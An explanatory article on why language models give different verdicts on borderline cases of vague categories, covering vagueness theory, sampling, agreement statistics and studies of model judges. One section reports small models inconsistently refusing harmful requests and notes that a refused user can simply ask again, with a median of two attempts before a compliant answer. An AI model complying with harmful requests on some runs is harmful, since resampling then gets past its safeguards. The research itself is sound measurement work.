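# When language models disagree with themselves on borderline cases of vague categories

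## What does it mean for a model to disagree with itself about a vague category?

People often ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether a post, a book or a scene falls under some word, such as "harmful" or "explicit". Suppose a model is given a short summary of a film scene in which two adults begin to undress each other by lamplight and the camera turns to the window. When asked whether the scene is explicit, the model may answer "explicit" on one run and "not explicit" on the next, even though the summary and the question are the same. Self-disagreement means that one model, or one person, gives different verdicts (labels) on the same item on different occasions, or under different wordings that mean the same.

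A clear case of a model disagreeing with itself needs the same item, the same question (or a real paraphrase of it) and two verdicts that cannot both be true. Something close to this happened in Iowa in 2023, after a new state law barred school library books that describe a sex act. The Mason City school district took a list of commonly challenged books and asked ChatGPT about each one, using the law's own words, then removed nineteen. When journalists later asked ChatGPT whether those nineteen contained explicit or sexual scenes, it said only four did, according to PopSci's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023). Most of that gap is weak evidence of self-disagreement, because the two questions differ in meaning, and a novel can describe a sex act without being explicit. The answers about *The Kite Runner* are closer to a contradiction. One placed the novel among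 those with little or no explicit sexual content, and a later one said that it describes a sexual assault, though both could be true.

### Vague words and the heap

"Explicit" is prone to this problem because it is a vague predicate. A vague predicate, such as "tall" or "harmful", clearly applies to some cases and clearly fails to apply to others, with no sharp line between them. Its borderline cases are those to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) gives a man 180 cm tall as a borderline case of "tall". Measuring him again would not settle whether he is tall, because his height is already known.

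More information helps with some doubtful cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Roy Sorensen gives the example of a boy who may or may not look obese, where calculating his body mass index may settle the question. He distinguishes such cases from those that no inquiry could settle. Similarly, if a film summary ends with a couple closing the bedroom door, someone who watched the film could clear up a doubt that the summary leaves open. Strictly speaking, a case is vague only if the doubt remains after all the relevant information is given.

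The oldest puzzle about such words is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap". It consists of three statements that each look true: ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap, and one grain does not make a heap. Starting with ten thousand grains and applying the second statement 9,999 times implies that one grain makes a heap, which contradicts the third. The obvious solution is to reject the second statement, but then there would have to be a threshold, a point on the scale at which one grain changes the verdict from no to yes. Philosophers disagree over whether vague words have thresholds that nobody can find or have none at all.

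A classifier that must answer yes or no has to draw a line even when the category is vague. Égré recounts that in 1907 the mathematician Émile Borel thought questions about whether "heap" applies were "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". The same objection applies whenever a model must answer a question about a vague category with a single label.

### A ladder of film scenes

The same puzzle arises for "explicit". Picture a ladder of twelve scene summaries, each about the same two adults in the same room. On the first rung they kiss goodnight. By the fourth the kiss has gone on for some time and one of them has unbuttoned the other's shirt. On the sixth they lie under a sheet with bare shoulders, and the scene cuts away. The eighth mentions brief nudity and makes it plain that they are having sex, mostly out of frame. The twelfth states that the film shows the whole act in full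 view. Nobody would call the first rung explicit or hesitate over the twelfth. (If the rungs look too far apart, one can always write another summary to go between two of them.)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a series of this kind must be ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbours must differ only slightly, and the word must be true at one end and false at the other. The idea that a slight difference can never change whether the word applies is called tolerance. It leads to the forced march, in which a speaker who says "not explicit" on the first rung, climbs one rung at a time and never lets a small step change the verdict ends up calling the twelfth rung not explicit. Real labellers, human or machine, change their verdict at some rung, and the question about self-disagreement is whether they change it at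 the same rung each time.

Scenes are harder to put in order than heights because height is one number, while a scene has nudity, length, tone and purpose. A ladder of scenes works only as long as its author makes all four rise together, and in scenes outside the ladder they vary separately.

### Ambiguity, degree and criterion

A word is ambiguous if it has several meanings. "Explicit", for example, means "clearly stated" in "explicit instructions" but something different when people sort films. The person who wrote the question can remove this ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend. A word is vague if it is still unclear whether it applies in some cases after its meaning has been specified. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "harmful" as an example of a word that is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm,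 and even after a moderator has settled on emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a particular insult causes enough of it to count. They describe "tall" as having a single meaning with no sharp boundary.

Égré adds a rough test for telling vagueness from ambiguity. The ways of making a vague word precise are similar to each other ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), while the meanings of an ambiguous word like "bat" are usually unrelated. The kinds of harm fall somewhere between, which suggests that the line between vagueness and ambiguity is not perfectly sharp.

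Vagueness also has more than one source. A criterion is the feature, or mix of features, by which one judges an item. Degree vagueness is unclarity about how much of a fixed criterion is enough. For example, people may agree that "explicit" depends on how much nudity a scene shows, but be unsure whether a bare back, a second of full nudity, or a minute of it is enough. Criterial vagueness is unclarity about which criterion decides membership. People may be unsure whether nudity or sexual purpose makes a scene explicit. A scene set in a life-drawing class with a nude adult model has plenty of nudity but no sexual purpose, while a scene between two fully dressed adults can have a sexual purpose but no nudity.

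*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) draws the same distinction with sport. One person thinks a sport needs competition and something like a game, so chess counts. Two others look for physical effort, which rules out chess, but they may still disagree about whether hiking is strenuous enough. Psychologists had tended to explain a single person's changes of verdict by a shifting threshold. The paper points out that a shifting criterion would also produce such changes, and that the two have different effects. Lowering the threshold counts more scenes as explicit without changing their order, while changing the criterion reorders them, so that the life-drawing class drops from near the top to near the bottom. The same check works on a model's verdicts if the test includes some items that are not on the ladder.

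### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Then a separate step, sampling, picks a token at random in proportion to those probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the textbook treatment. The conversion follows this formula:

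$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. For a question with two possible labels, treated for simplicity as single tokens, only the gap between the two scores matters. Suppose that on the seventh rung of the ladder "explicit" scores 0.4 higher than "not explicit". At temperature 1 its probability is 0.60. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.69, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.55. On the twelfth rung the gap might be 6, which gives a probability above 0.997 at temperature 1. Two independent runs at temperature 1 will then differ nearly half the time on the seventh rung and about once in two hundred on the twelfth.

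Runs often differ even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the token with the highest score. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that some models acting as safety judges changed some of their votes between runs at this setting. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), attributes most of this variation to server load. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes with the load. This can change the order of arithmetic operations, which changes the rounding and shifts the scores slightly. When two labels have nearly equal scores, a slight shift can change which one the model picks.

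*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of automatic graders, shows how close the probabilities of two verdicts have to be for a model to switch between them. One grader, Jev, estimates the probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. Over five passes through the same material, its probabilities moved at least slightly for most pairs of answer and criterion. Yet on RiceChem, a set of chemistry answers, only about 3% of pairs changed verdict, and all of them had an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. An operator screening for explicit scenes could set the cut-off at 0.3, for instance, if missing an explicit scene were worse than flagging a harmless one. The unstable region would presumably move with it.

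Many models write out some reasoning before they give a label, so sampling introduces randomness at every token of that reasoning. Reasoning that happens to open with the nudity in a scene may lead to one verdict, while reasoning that opens with the scene's restrained tone may lead to the other. In either case, the label's probability may be close to 1 by the time the model reaches it. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three models each answered the same question about a contested restriction both ways on different runs, and their findings on whether it met the legal standard changed with the verdict. The researchers traced the instability on such questions to differences in how much weight the models gave the same arguments from run to run. A high probability on the label is therefore poor evidence of a steady verdict, since it may reflect only what the model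 has just written.

### What can change while the item stays the same

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question more than once. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a study of whether replies to online posts persuade, had eight models make the same judgments three times. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer all three times on 89.8% of items. A model's flip rate is the share of items on which at least one verdict differs across repeated runs or rewordings, so GPT-5.5's was about 10%.

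Rewording the question is a stricter test of consistency. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models whether a fixed procedure could settle each of several hundred conditions taken from rules and regulations, or whether the condition needed a judge. "Needs a judge" is itself a vague category. When the conditions were reworded using a fixed template, Claude Opus changed its label on 33% of borderline items and 5% of clear ones, and GPT-4o did so on 44% and 7%. Rhodes cautions that the effect depends on the model and the method of rewording. Rewording can also slightly change the question. "Explicit" and "sexually graphic" both apply to the most extreme scenes and neither applies to the mildest, but a borderline scene might well be one without being the other. A model that changes its verdict between those two wordings could therefore be correct both times.

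A model's verdict can also depend on order and context. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models assign blame in everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum. They varied whether the explanation came before or after the verdict and where the instructions appeared in the prompt. Verdicts matched across these versions of the task only 67.6% of the time. On the film ladder, context would include the summaries a model has already judged in the same conversation, so it may judge the seventh rung differently after six tame scenes than after five frank ones.

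Lastly, the model may change while its name stays the same. The main runs of Jev used "jev-latest", an alias that its maker can point to a new version, and did not record which version answered. A stability check on the same day did record the version and found only one throughout. A verdict that changes between versions is strictly a disagreement between two models, but without a record of the version it looks like one model disagreeing with itself.

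### Inconstant or inconsistent

The philosopher David Ripley distinguishes two senses of "inconsistent", the word people would naturally use for all this. A student whose test grades go up and down is inconsistent in the everyday sense, for which Ripley prefers "inconstant". In the philosopher's sense, to be inconsistent is to hold a contradiction. A model that disagrees with itself is inconstant, as when it calls the seventh rung explicit on Monday and not explicit on Tuesday. It would be inconsistent in the philosopher's sense if it maintained, in a single answer, that the scene both is and is not explicit.

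People, at least, can agree with apparent contradictions about borderline cases. In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) showed 149 students seven pairs of a circle and a square, ranging from far apart at the top to touching at the bottom. Each student rated their agreement with one sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", for each pair on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, agreement was higher for the middle pairs than for those at the two ends, and most students gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7. One possible explanation is that "near" changes its meaning between its two occurrences, which would make the apparent contradiction a very quick case of inconstancy. But students also agreed with the shorter "both is and isn't near the square", where "near" occurs only once, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

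In a forced choice, a model cannot answer "both" or "neither", so its indecision about a scene can show up only as different labels on different runs. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, make a similar point about people: a competent speaker who has to choose between "tall" and "not tall" for a borderline case may use each on different occasions. They also warn that such variation does not prove vagueness. Someone who calls a square a rectangle half the time and a rhombus the other half is alternating between two exact words, both of them correct. By the same reasoning, a model's changing labels do not show that the item was borderline, since the model may just be bad at the task.

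Still, a model could be steady on the first and twelfth rungs and waver on the seventh for either of two reasons. The first is miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities a model gives and how often the corresponding labels turn out to be right. For example, the model might give "explicit" a probability of 0.6 where the evidence supports 0.9, so sampling would change the label between runs more often than it should. The second is that the model has no stable standard for drawing the line. It might judge by nudity on one run and by sexual purpose on the next, or keep the same criterion but set a higher threshold. In that case, the model has no line of its own for its probabilities to be wrong about.

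## How is self-disagreement near a threshold measured?

The starting point is p, the probability that a model says yes to a particular item under a particular prompt. Suppose it calls the seventh scene on the ladder "explicit" with probability p. Two independent runs can differ in two ways: yes and then no, with probability p(1 − p), or no and then yes, with probability (1 − p)p. Adding the two gives the chance that the runs differ:

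$$d = 2p(1-p)$$

If a model gives one of two labels with probability p, two independent runs on the same case disagree with probability d = 2p(1 − p). Disagreement is highest at p = 0.5, where d = 0.5, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The fall is slow at first. Two runs still differ 48% of the time at p = 0.6, and even a model that strongly favours one label, with p = 0.9, gives different labels in 18% of pairs of runs.

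One runs the model n times, counts k yes verdicts, and takes the share of pairs of runs whose verdicts differ, which is 2k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). Seven yes verdicts in ten runs give 21 differing pairs out of 45, or 0.47. This assumes that the runs are independent. If a provider sometimes returns a stored answer instead of running the model again, the runs will agree more than they should. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), a study of models that compare other models' answers, treats its own figures as lower bounds for this reason.

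### From one item to a whole test

The flip rate, the share of items on which at least one verdict differs, depends heavily on the number of runs. If the model gives one of two verdicts with probability p on each run, the chance that n runs of an item include both verdicts is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.9, this is 18% for two runs, 27% for three, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable, since they can differ even when p is the same.

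The term "flip rate" also causes confusion, because some researchers use it for the share of pairs of runs that differ. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. Its verdict changed at least once on 20% of items, but two runs on the same item differed only 6.4% of the time. The figures are consistent because 32% of pairs of runs differed on the items whose verdict changed, and 32% of 20% is 6.4%.

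An average flip rate can also hide how flips are distributed across items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two model judges each had a mean flip rate of about 14% over 29 tasks. Many tasks had no flips, while on others the verdicts split almost evenly. For vague categories, this distribution matters more than the mean, because a few very unstable items would need a different explanation from slight instability across all items.

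The majority share is the share of runs that give an item's most common verdict. With two labels, it ranges from 0.5 to 1. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), which tests whether models refuse harmful requests consistently, uses it with three labels and counts a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of 20 responses share a label. With few runs, the majority share overstates a model's consistency. Three tosses of a fair coin always include at least two matching results, and the average majority share is 0.75. With twenty tosses, the average is 0.59, much closer to the true value of 0.5.

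### Why kappa and alpha fall when labels are lopsided

None of these measures corrects for chance agreement. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a label that applies 95% of the time. Two raters who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²), so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. For two runs over the same set of items,

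$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

where p_o is the share of items on which the runs agree and p_c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each run used each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance can have a large effect. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog should breed. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but 52 of those agreements were "yes". Chance alone would have produced 86% agreement, so kappa was only 0.18. The researchers then altered the data so that 27 of the 53 agreements were "yes" and 26 were "no". Kappa rose to 0.77, even though the examiners still disagreed on seven dogs.

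Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way, but it can handle more than two runs, missing verdicts and ordered scales. It equals one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For yes-or-no verdicts on a large set of items, this is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } 2p(1-p)}{2m(1-m)}$$

where m is the overall share of yes verdicts. Suppose two runs differ on 5% of items. If half of all verdicts are yes, alpha is 0.90. If only 3% are yes, as might happen in a moderation queue where few posts break the rules, alpha is 0.14. As *Measuring agreement among several raters* points out, all kappa-like measures can come out low despite high agreement.

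Alpha simplifies to the variance of p across items, divided by m(1 − m), so it measures both how steady the verdicts are and how well they separate the items. A test with only scenes near the threshold will have an alpha close to zero, because every p is close to 0.5. Adding some very tame and very graphic scenes will raise alpha without changing the model. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models check three times whether summaries matched their source articles, and found alphas of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, against a conventional standard of 0.8. These figures can be used to compare the three models on that test, but they would be a poor guide to the models' alphas on a different mix of items.

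The safest approach is to report alpha or kappa together with the raw disagreement and the agreement for each label. The two examiners' agreement was 94% for "yes" but only 22% for "no", which helps explain why kappa was low in a way that the kappa value alone cannot.

### The response curve

To describe what happens near a threshold, one needs to know how p changes from item to item. The standard assumption is an S-shaped curve:

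$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(b-t)}}$$

Here b is the item's position on the scale, t is the threshold (the position at which p is 0.5), and a is the steepness of the curve. The formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams and questionnaires. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply a version with several thresholds to models that give ratings. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) fits such curves to the labels that people and image classifiers gave to pictures ranging gradually from duck to rabbit, and estimates the threshold and steepness separately.

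Suppose a model's threshold for "explicit" falls exactly on the seventh rung of the ladder, the rungs are one unit apart, and a = 2.

| Rungs | Distance from threshold | Probability of the likelier verdict | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 and 8 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 5 and 9 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

By the fourth and tenth rungs, the chance that two answers disagree is about one in two hundred. Changing the steepness, a, changes the width of the unstable band but leaves the peak at 0.50. The probability of a yes rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 4.4/a rungs, which is about two rungs when a = 2 and almost nine when a = 0.5. If the model gives its label without reasoning first, doubling the temperature halves a.

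### Why the location of the flips proves little

The same curve can arise in more than one way. The model might apply a fixed threshold but misjudge each scene by a small random amount, or it might judge each scene perfectly but apply a threshold that varies randomly from run to run. If the misjudgments and the threshold shifts have the same distribution, both processes produce the same value of p on every rung.

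Switching between criteria can also concentrate flips in the middle of the ladder. A model that judged by nudity on half its runs and by sexual purpose on the other half would give steady verdicts at both ends, because the tamest scenes have neither and the most graphic have both. The two criteria could give different verdicts only in the middle. A miscalibrated model whose probabilities were all too close to 0.5 would flip too often along the whole ladder, but still most often in the middle.

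Any noisy threshold rule is therefore least consistent at the boundary, so we can't distinguish between these explanations just by finding that labels flip most often there. In Rhodes's rule-sorting experiment, rewording changed far more labels on borderline conditions than on clear ones, which is consistent with all of these explanations.

Flips are also most common near the boundary in tasks that have a right answer. Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012), in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, analysed data from 39 people who judged whether strings of letters were Dutch words. Each person saw one block of 500 strings twice, usually several weeks apart, and gave the same answer about 83% of the time. For the rarest words, consistency fell to nearly 50%. Whether a string is a Dutch word is much less vague than whether a scene is explicit, so most of this inconsistency presumably came from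 people's patchy knowledge of rare words. A model could produce the same pattern just by being unsure of the facts.

### What can tell the explanations apart

The width of the unstable band is more informative, if there is another band to compare it with. A band five rungs wide might reflect a vague word, a high temperature or errors in reading the scenes. One way to separate these causes is to ask the same model a sharper question about the same scenes, such as whether the summary mentions nudity. If the band for that question is narrow and the band for "explicit" is wide, reading errors are an unlikely cause.

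A control set of clear cases helps show how much of a model's self-disagreement is not due to vagueness. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, built one for models that judge whether another AI system acted safely. They drew 300 records from a benchmark in which people had labelled every record under both a strict and a lenient standard, and used disagreement between the labels to pick 150 ambiguous records and 150 clear ones. When the policy was reworded without changing its meaning, 18% to 43% of the judges' changed verdicts, or flips, were on clear records. That share depends on the mix of records, and ambiguous ones make up only about 10% of the full benchmark, so the researchers treat it as an upper bound. The flip rate on clear records is easier to interpret. For the four main judges, it was 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points higher under the rewordings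 than between identical runs, so some of their instability was not caused by borderline cases.

A control set can also reveal a change in the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of models that score school essays, found that rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of five shifts in harshness between model versions.

Rewordings are the other essential ingredient. Repeating one prompt shows how much a model varies under that prompt, but a model could give the same verdict every time and still change it when "must not" becomes "is prohibited from". Anyone who tests rewordings has to subtract the flips that would have happened anyway, and Weng and colleagues define an excess flip rate for this:

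$$\text{excess} = P(\text{flip after rewording}) - P(\text{flip on an identical rerun})$$

Three annotators had to agree that each rewording preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk it tolerated. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts under these rewordings, but it also changed 6.8% on identical reruns. Its excess over the rerun rate was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.7% on reruns and had an excess of 3.6 points. If the rerun rate had not been subtracted, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of the four main judges.

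### The nesting test

Researchers can also use rewordings to check whether a model has moved its threshold or changed its criterion. Suppose the model sorts the same hundred scenes as explicit or not under two wordings of the question. If only the threshold moves, every scene the model calls explicit under the stricter wording is also one it calls explicit under the looser wording. If the criterion changes, the model calls some scenes explicit only under the first wording and others only under the second.

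Verheyen and Storms (2013) developed a statistical version of this idea for people's category judgments in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*. If one group accepts hiking as a sport more readily than darts and another group does the reverse, they are probably using different criteria. The film test needs some items from outside the ladder, such as the life-drawing class and the sexual scene between two clothed adults, because the sets could not cross on the ladder itself.

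A correlation stays the same when the threshold moves by the same amount for every item, so it can't replace this test. The 12 models in Sunkavalli's audit had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

The test does not work on two runs with the same wording if the model judges each scene in a separate call. Each scene then gets its own random draw, so a run does not have a single threshold. If the model is equally likely to accept or reject each of two scenes, there is a one in eight chance that run 1 accepts only one of them and run 2 accepts only the other, so the sets cross although no criterion has changed. The test requires something that keeps the threshold the same across items. A wording can do this because it is the same in every call. A shared context, in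 which the model judges all the scenes in one conversation, can also do this, though earlier verdicts may then influence later ones. Shuffling the order of the scenes between conversations would help separate the two effects.

Even when two wordings set different thresholds, random noise can make an answer flip the wrong way, with a yes under the stricter wording and a no under the looser one. For a scene on the seventh rung, with a = 2, about 2% of flips go the wrong way if the thresholds are at 6 and 8, and about 27% do if they are at 6.75 and 7.25. A few wrong-way flips are therefore weak evidence of a changed criterion, and the evidence is stronger only if there are more of them than the noise between identical runs would produce. Repeating each wording many times and comparing the estimated values of p would make the test more sensitive.

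In a real example, Weng and colleagues had five judges each assess 200 records under a strict and a lenient policy. When the policy became more lenient, 515 verdicts moved from "unsafe" to "safe" and one moved the other way. This is almost perfect nesting, but it was an easy case because the two policies covered the same risks and differed only in how much risk they allowed. The change was also large enough to flip between 32% and 71% of each judge's verdicts, which left little room for verdicts to move the other way. The result shows that these judges can follow a change of threshold when the policy spells it out. It is much less clear how they would respond if someone replaced "explicit" with "sexually graphic" without intending to change the threshold.

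A statistical model can do the same job without counting crossings. Choi and colleagues give each wording its own steepness and thresholds but give each item one position that all wordings share. This assumes a single order of items, so a change of criterion should make the model fit poorly. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) splits the log-odds of a verdict, log(p/(1 − p)), into contributions from the item, the judge and the wording, plus a remainder. The wording's contribution is the same for every item, so it is equivalent to a moved threshold. The remainder includes both any reordering of the items and ordinary noise, so a large remainder would need further examination before it could be attributed to a change of criterion.

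### How many runs are enough?

With n independent runs, the standard error of an estimate of p is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For p = 0.5 and 20 runs, the standard error is about 0.11. The estimate could easily come out at 0.3 or 0.7, and halving the error would take 80 runs. Unanimous verdicts don't rule out self-disagreement either. An item with p = 0.9 has a 73% chance of getting the same verdict in all of three runs, and even twenty identical verdicts are compatible with a minority verdict that turns up as often as 14% of the time.

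The right number of runs depends on the purpose. To estimate the average disagreement over a whole test, running many items twice is better than running a few items many times. If 10% of pairs differ, a thousand items with two runs each give a standard error of about one percentage point. Finding the threshold or the width of the band takes many more runs on the items near the middle. Larsen found that for Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label from 20 responses 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 95.1% of the time. These averages come mostly from requests that the model refuses every time. They are also biased upward, more so for larger samples, because each sample is part of the 20 responses it is compared with. For an item with p close to 0.5, there is no stable majority to find, and more runs would only confirm that the model is split.

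Sometimes p can be measured without repeating the question. Ba and colleagues read it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible verdict tokens. This works if the provider reveals those probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first.

### Noise from the labelling

Many experiments collect free-text responses and have a second model label them, so they count the labeller's inconsistency as the first model's. Larsen measured this using requests for which all five responses at temperature 0 were identical, character for character. The labeller, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such requests to Qwen 2.5 7B and 1 of 643 to Llama 3.1 8B. The labeller therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at that temperature. It ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

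Small labelling errors add up over many runs. If a labeller picks the wrong one of two labels at random for 2% of responses, a perfectly consistent model will appear to disagree with itself in about 4% of pairs and to have a flip rate of about 33% over twenty runs. Labelling some identical responses repeatedly, as Larsen did, gives an estimate of this noise.

Asking the model for a bare label avoids the need for a second model, but some replies may be unreadable. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained no usable verdict until the researcher forced a fixed output format. How researchers count such replies can greatly change the result. In tests by Weng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash had an excess flip rate of 7.6% when they left out unreadable replies to the reworded policies, and 26.6% when they counted each one as a flip.

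## How often do models change their verdict on the same item?

A model asked exactly the same question again usually gives the same verdict. In tests that asked recent models each question two or three times, verdicts changed on roughly 1% to 10% of items, depending on the model and the task. The figure is higher with small models, high temperatures and extra runs, and rewording the question can raise it much further. Most of the changes fall on a minority of items, so the average is a poor guide to any particular item.

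### Refusing harmful requests

When a chatbot refuses a request as too harmful, it puts the request on one side of a vague line, even though it doesn't apply a label like "explicit". Larsen tested how consistently four small open models make this decision (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Each model responded 20 times to each of 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, using five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

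The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once, first across the five runs at each temperature and then across all 20 runs.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

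On average, models changed their verdict on 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The last column is higher partly because it covers more runs and partly because it includes changes between temperatures.

Using three labels also raises the measured flip rates, since a move from refusal to partial compliance counts as a flip. When Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, the average flip rate over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging it with refusal instead cut the original 24.9% by more than half, to 11.4%. The line between refusal and compliance is itself vague, and counting partial compliance as refusal is one reasonable way to draw it.

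The labelling model matters too. Llama 3.1 70B also labelled the responses of two of the four models and agreed with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 89.1% of them (kappa 0.62). Keeping only the responses on which the two labellers agreed lowered the flip rate for those models from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this drop as labelling error, because the filter also removes responses that really were borderline.

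### Copyright and self-harm

Between 72% and 82% of requests got the same label on all 20 runs, depending on the model. Another 7% to 12% were unstable by Larsen's definition, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label.

Many of the unstable requests asked for copyrighted text. The 112 copyright requests had an average majority share of 0.568, and 89% of them were unstable. Requests about hacking averaged 0.862 and requests about misinformation 0.822, while requests about self-harm averaged 0.990, with none unstable. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing a protected text is a harm. That would be criterial vagueness, because copying song lyrics breaks a rule without endangering anyone.

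The flips may instead come from the model's patchy memory and a difficult labelling task. A small model that tries to quote a novel may remember a few lines and make up the rest, and the labeller then has to decide whether this counts as compliance. The categories are also rough, because the requests came without category labels and Larsen sorted them by keyword. This left 292 requests without a category, and the self-harm figure is based on just 15 requests.

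Each model was less stable on the requests it complied with more often, with rank correlations between compliance and stability of −0.47 to −0.70. Larsen interprets this as wavering on borderline requests, but the correlation arises partly because the models refuse most of these requests every time, so a request that gets any compliance will usually have mixed labels.

Such mixed requests are a practical weakness because a refused user can ask again. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of model and request that produced full compliance at least once. The median expected number of attempts before the first compliant answer was two.

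### Models as judges

Much of the other evidence comes from models that grade text written by people or other models. Their grading criteria, such as "better", "fluent" and "coherent", are also vague.

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three judges: Llama 3.1 70B, a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. The judges were least consistent when they had to pick the better of two chatbot conversations or declare a tie. Their alphas over three identical runs were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, lower than when they checked summaries against articles. Even Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same answer on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. It makes sense that choosing the better conversation is harder to do consistently than checking a summary against an article, though the choice between conversations also has three possible answers instead of two.

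*The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. Its flip rate is the share of runs that went against the majority verdict. The two judges' median flip rates were 4% and 6%, compared with the averages of about 14% mentioned earlier. For each judge, eight of the 29 pairs had rates above 20%. The study chose pairs in which both answers were good, and when the judges scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The judges therefore often had to choose between near equals, and their verdicts would probably be steadier on ordinary comparisons.

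Small models can be consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly (0.28 and 0.34) with the average score from nine people, who agreed closely with one another.

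### Sampling

In Sunkavalli's audit of essay grading, twelve models scored 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each at temperature 0.7. Differences between repeats accounted for 7.8% of the total variance in scores, a standard deviation of about 43 points on a 0 to 1,000 scale. If the pass mark were 600 and the errors were roughly bell-shaped, an essay that averaged 650 would fail about one run in eight. Lowering the temperature would be the simplest way to see how much of this variation comes from sampling.

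Sunkavalli then had eleven of the models rescore some of the essays at temperature 0. Sampling accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the model, and one model became deterministic. No model's average score moved by more than 9 points, so the lower temperature made scores more consistent without noticeably raising or lowering them overall.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average share of runs that disagreed with the majority verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one pair, GPT-4.1-mini's runs still split evenly.

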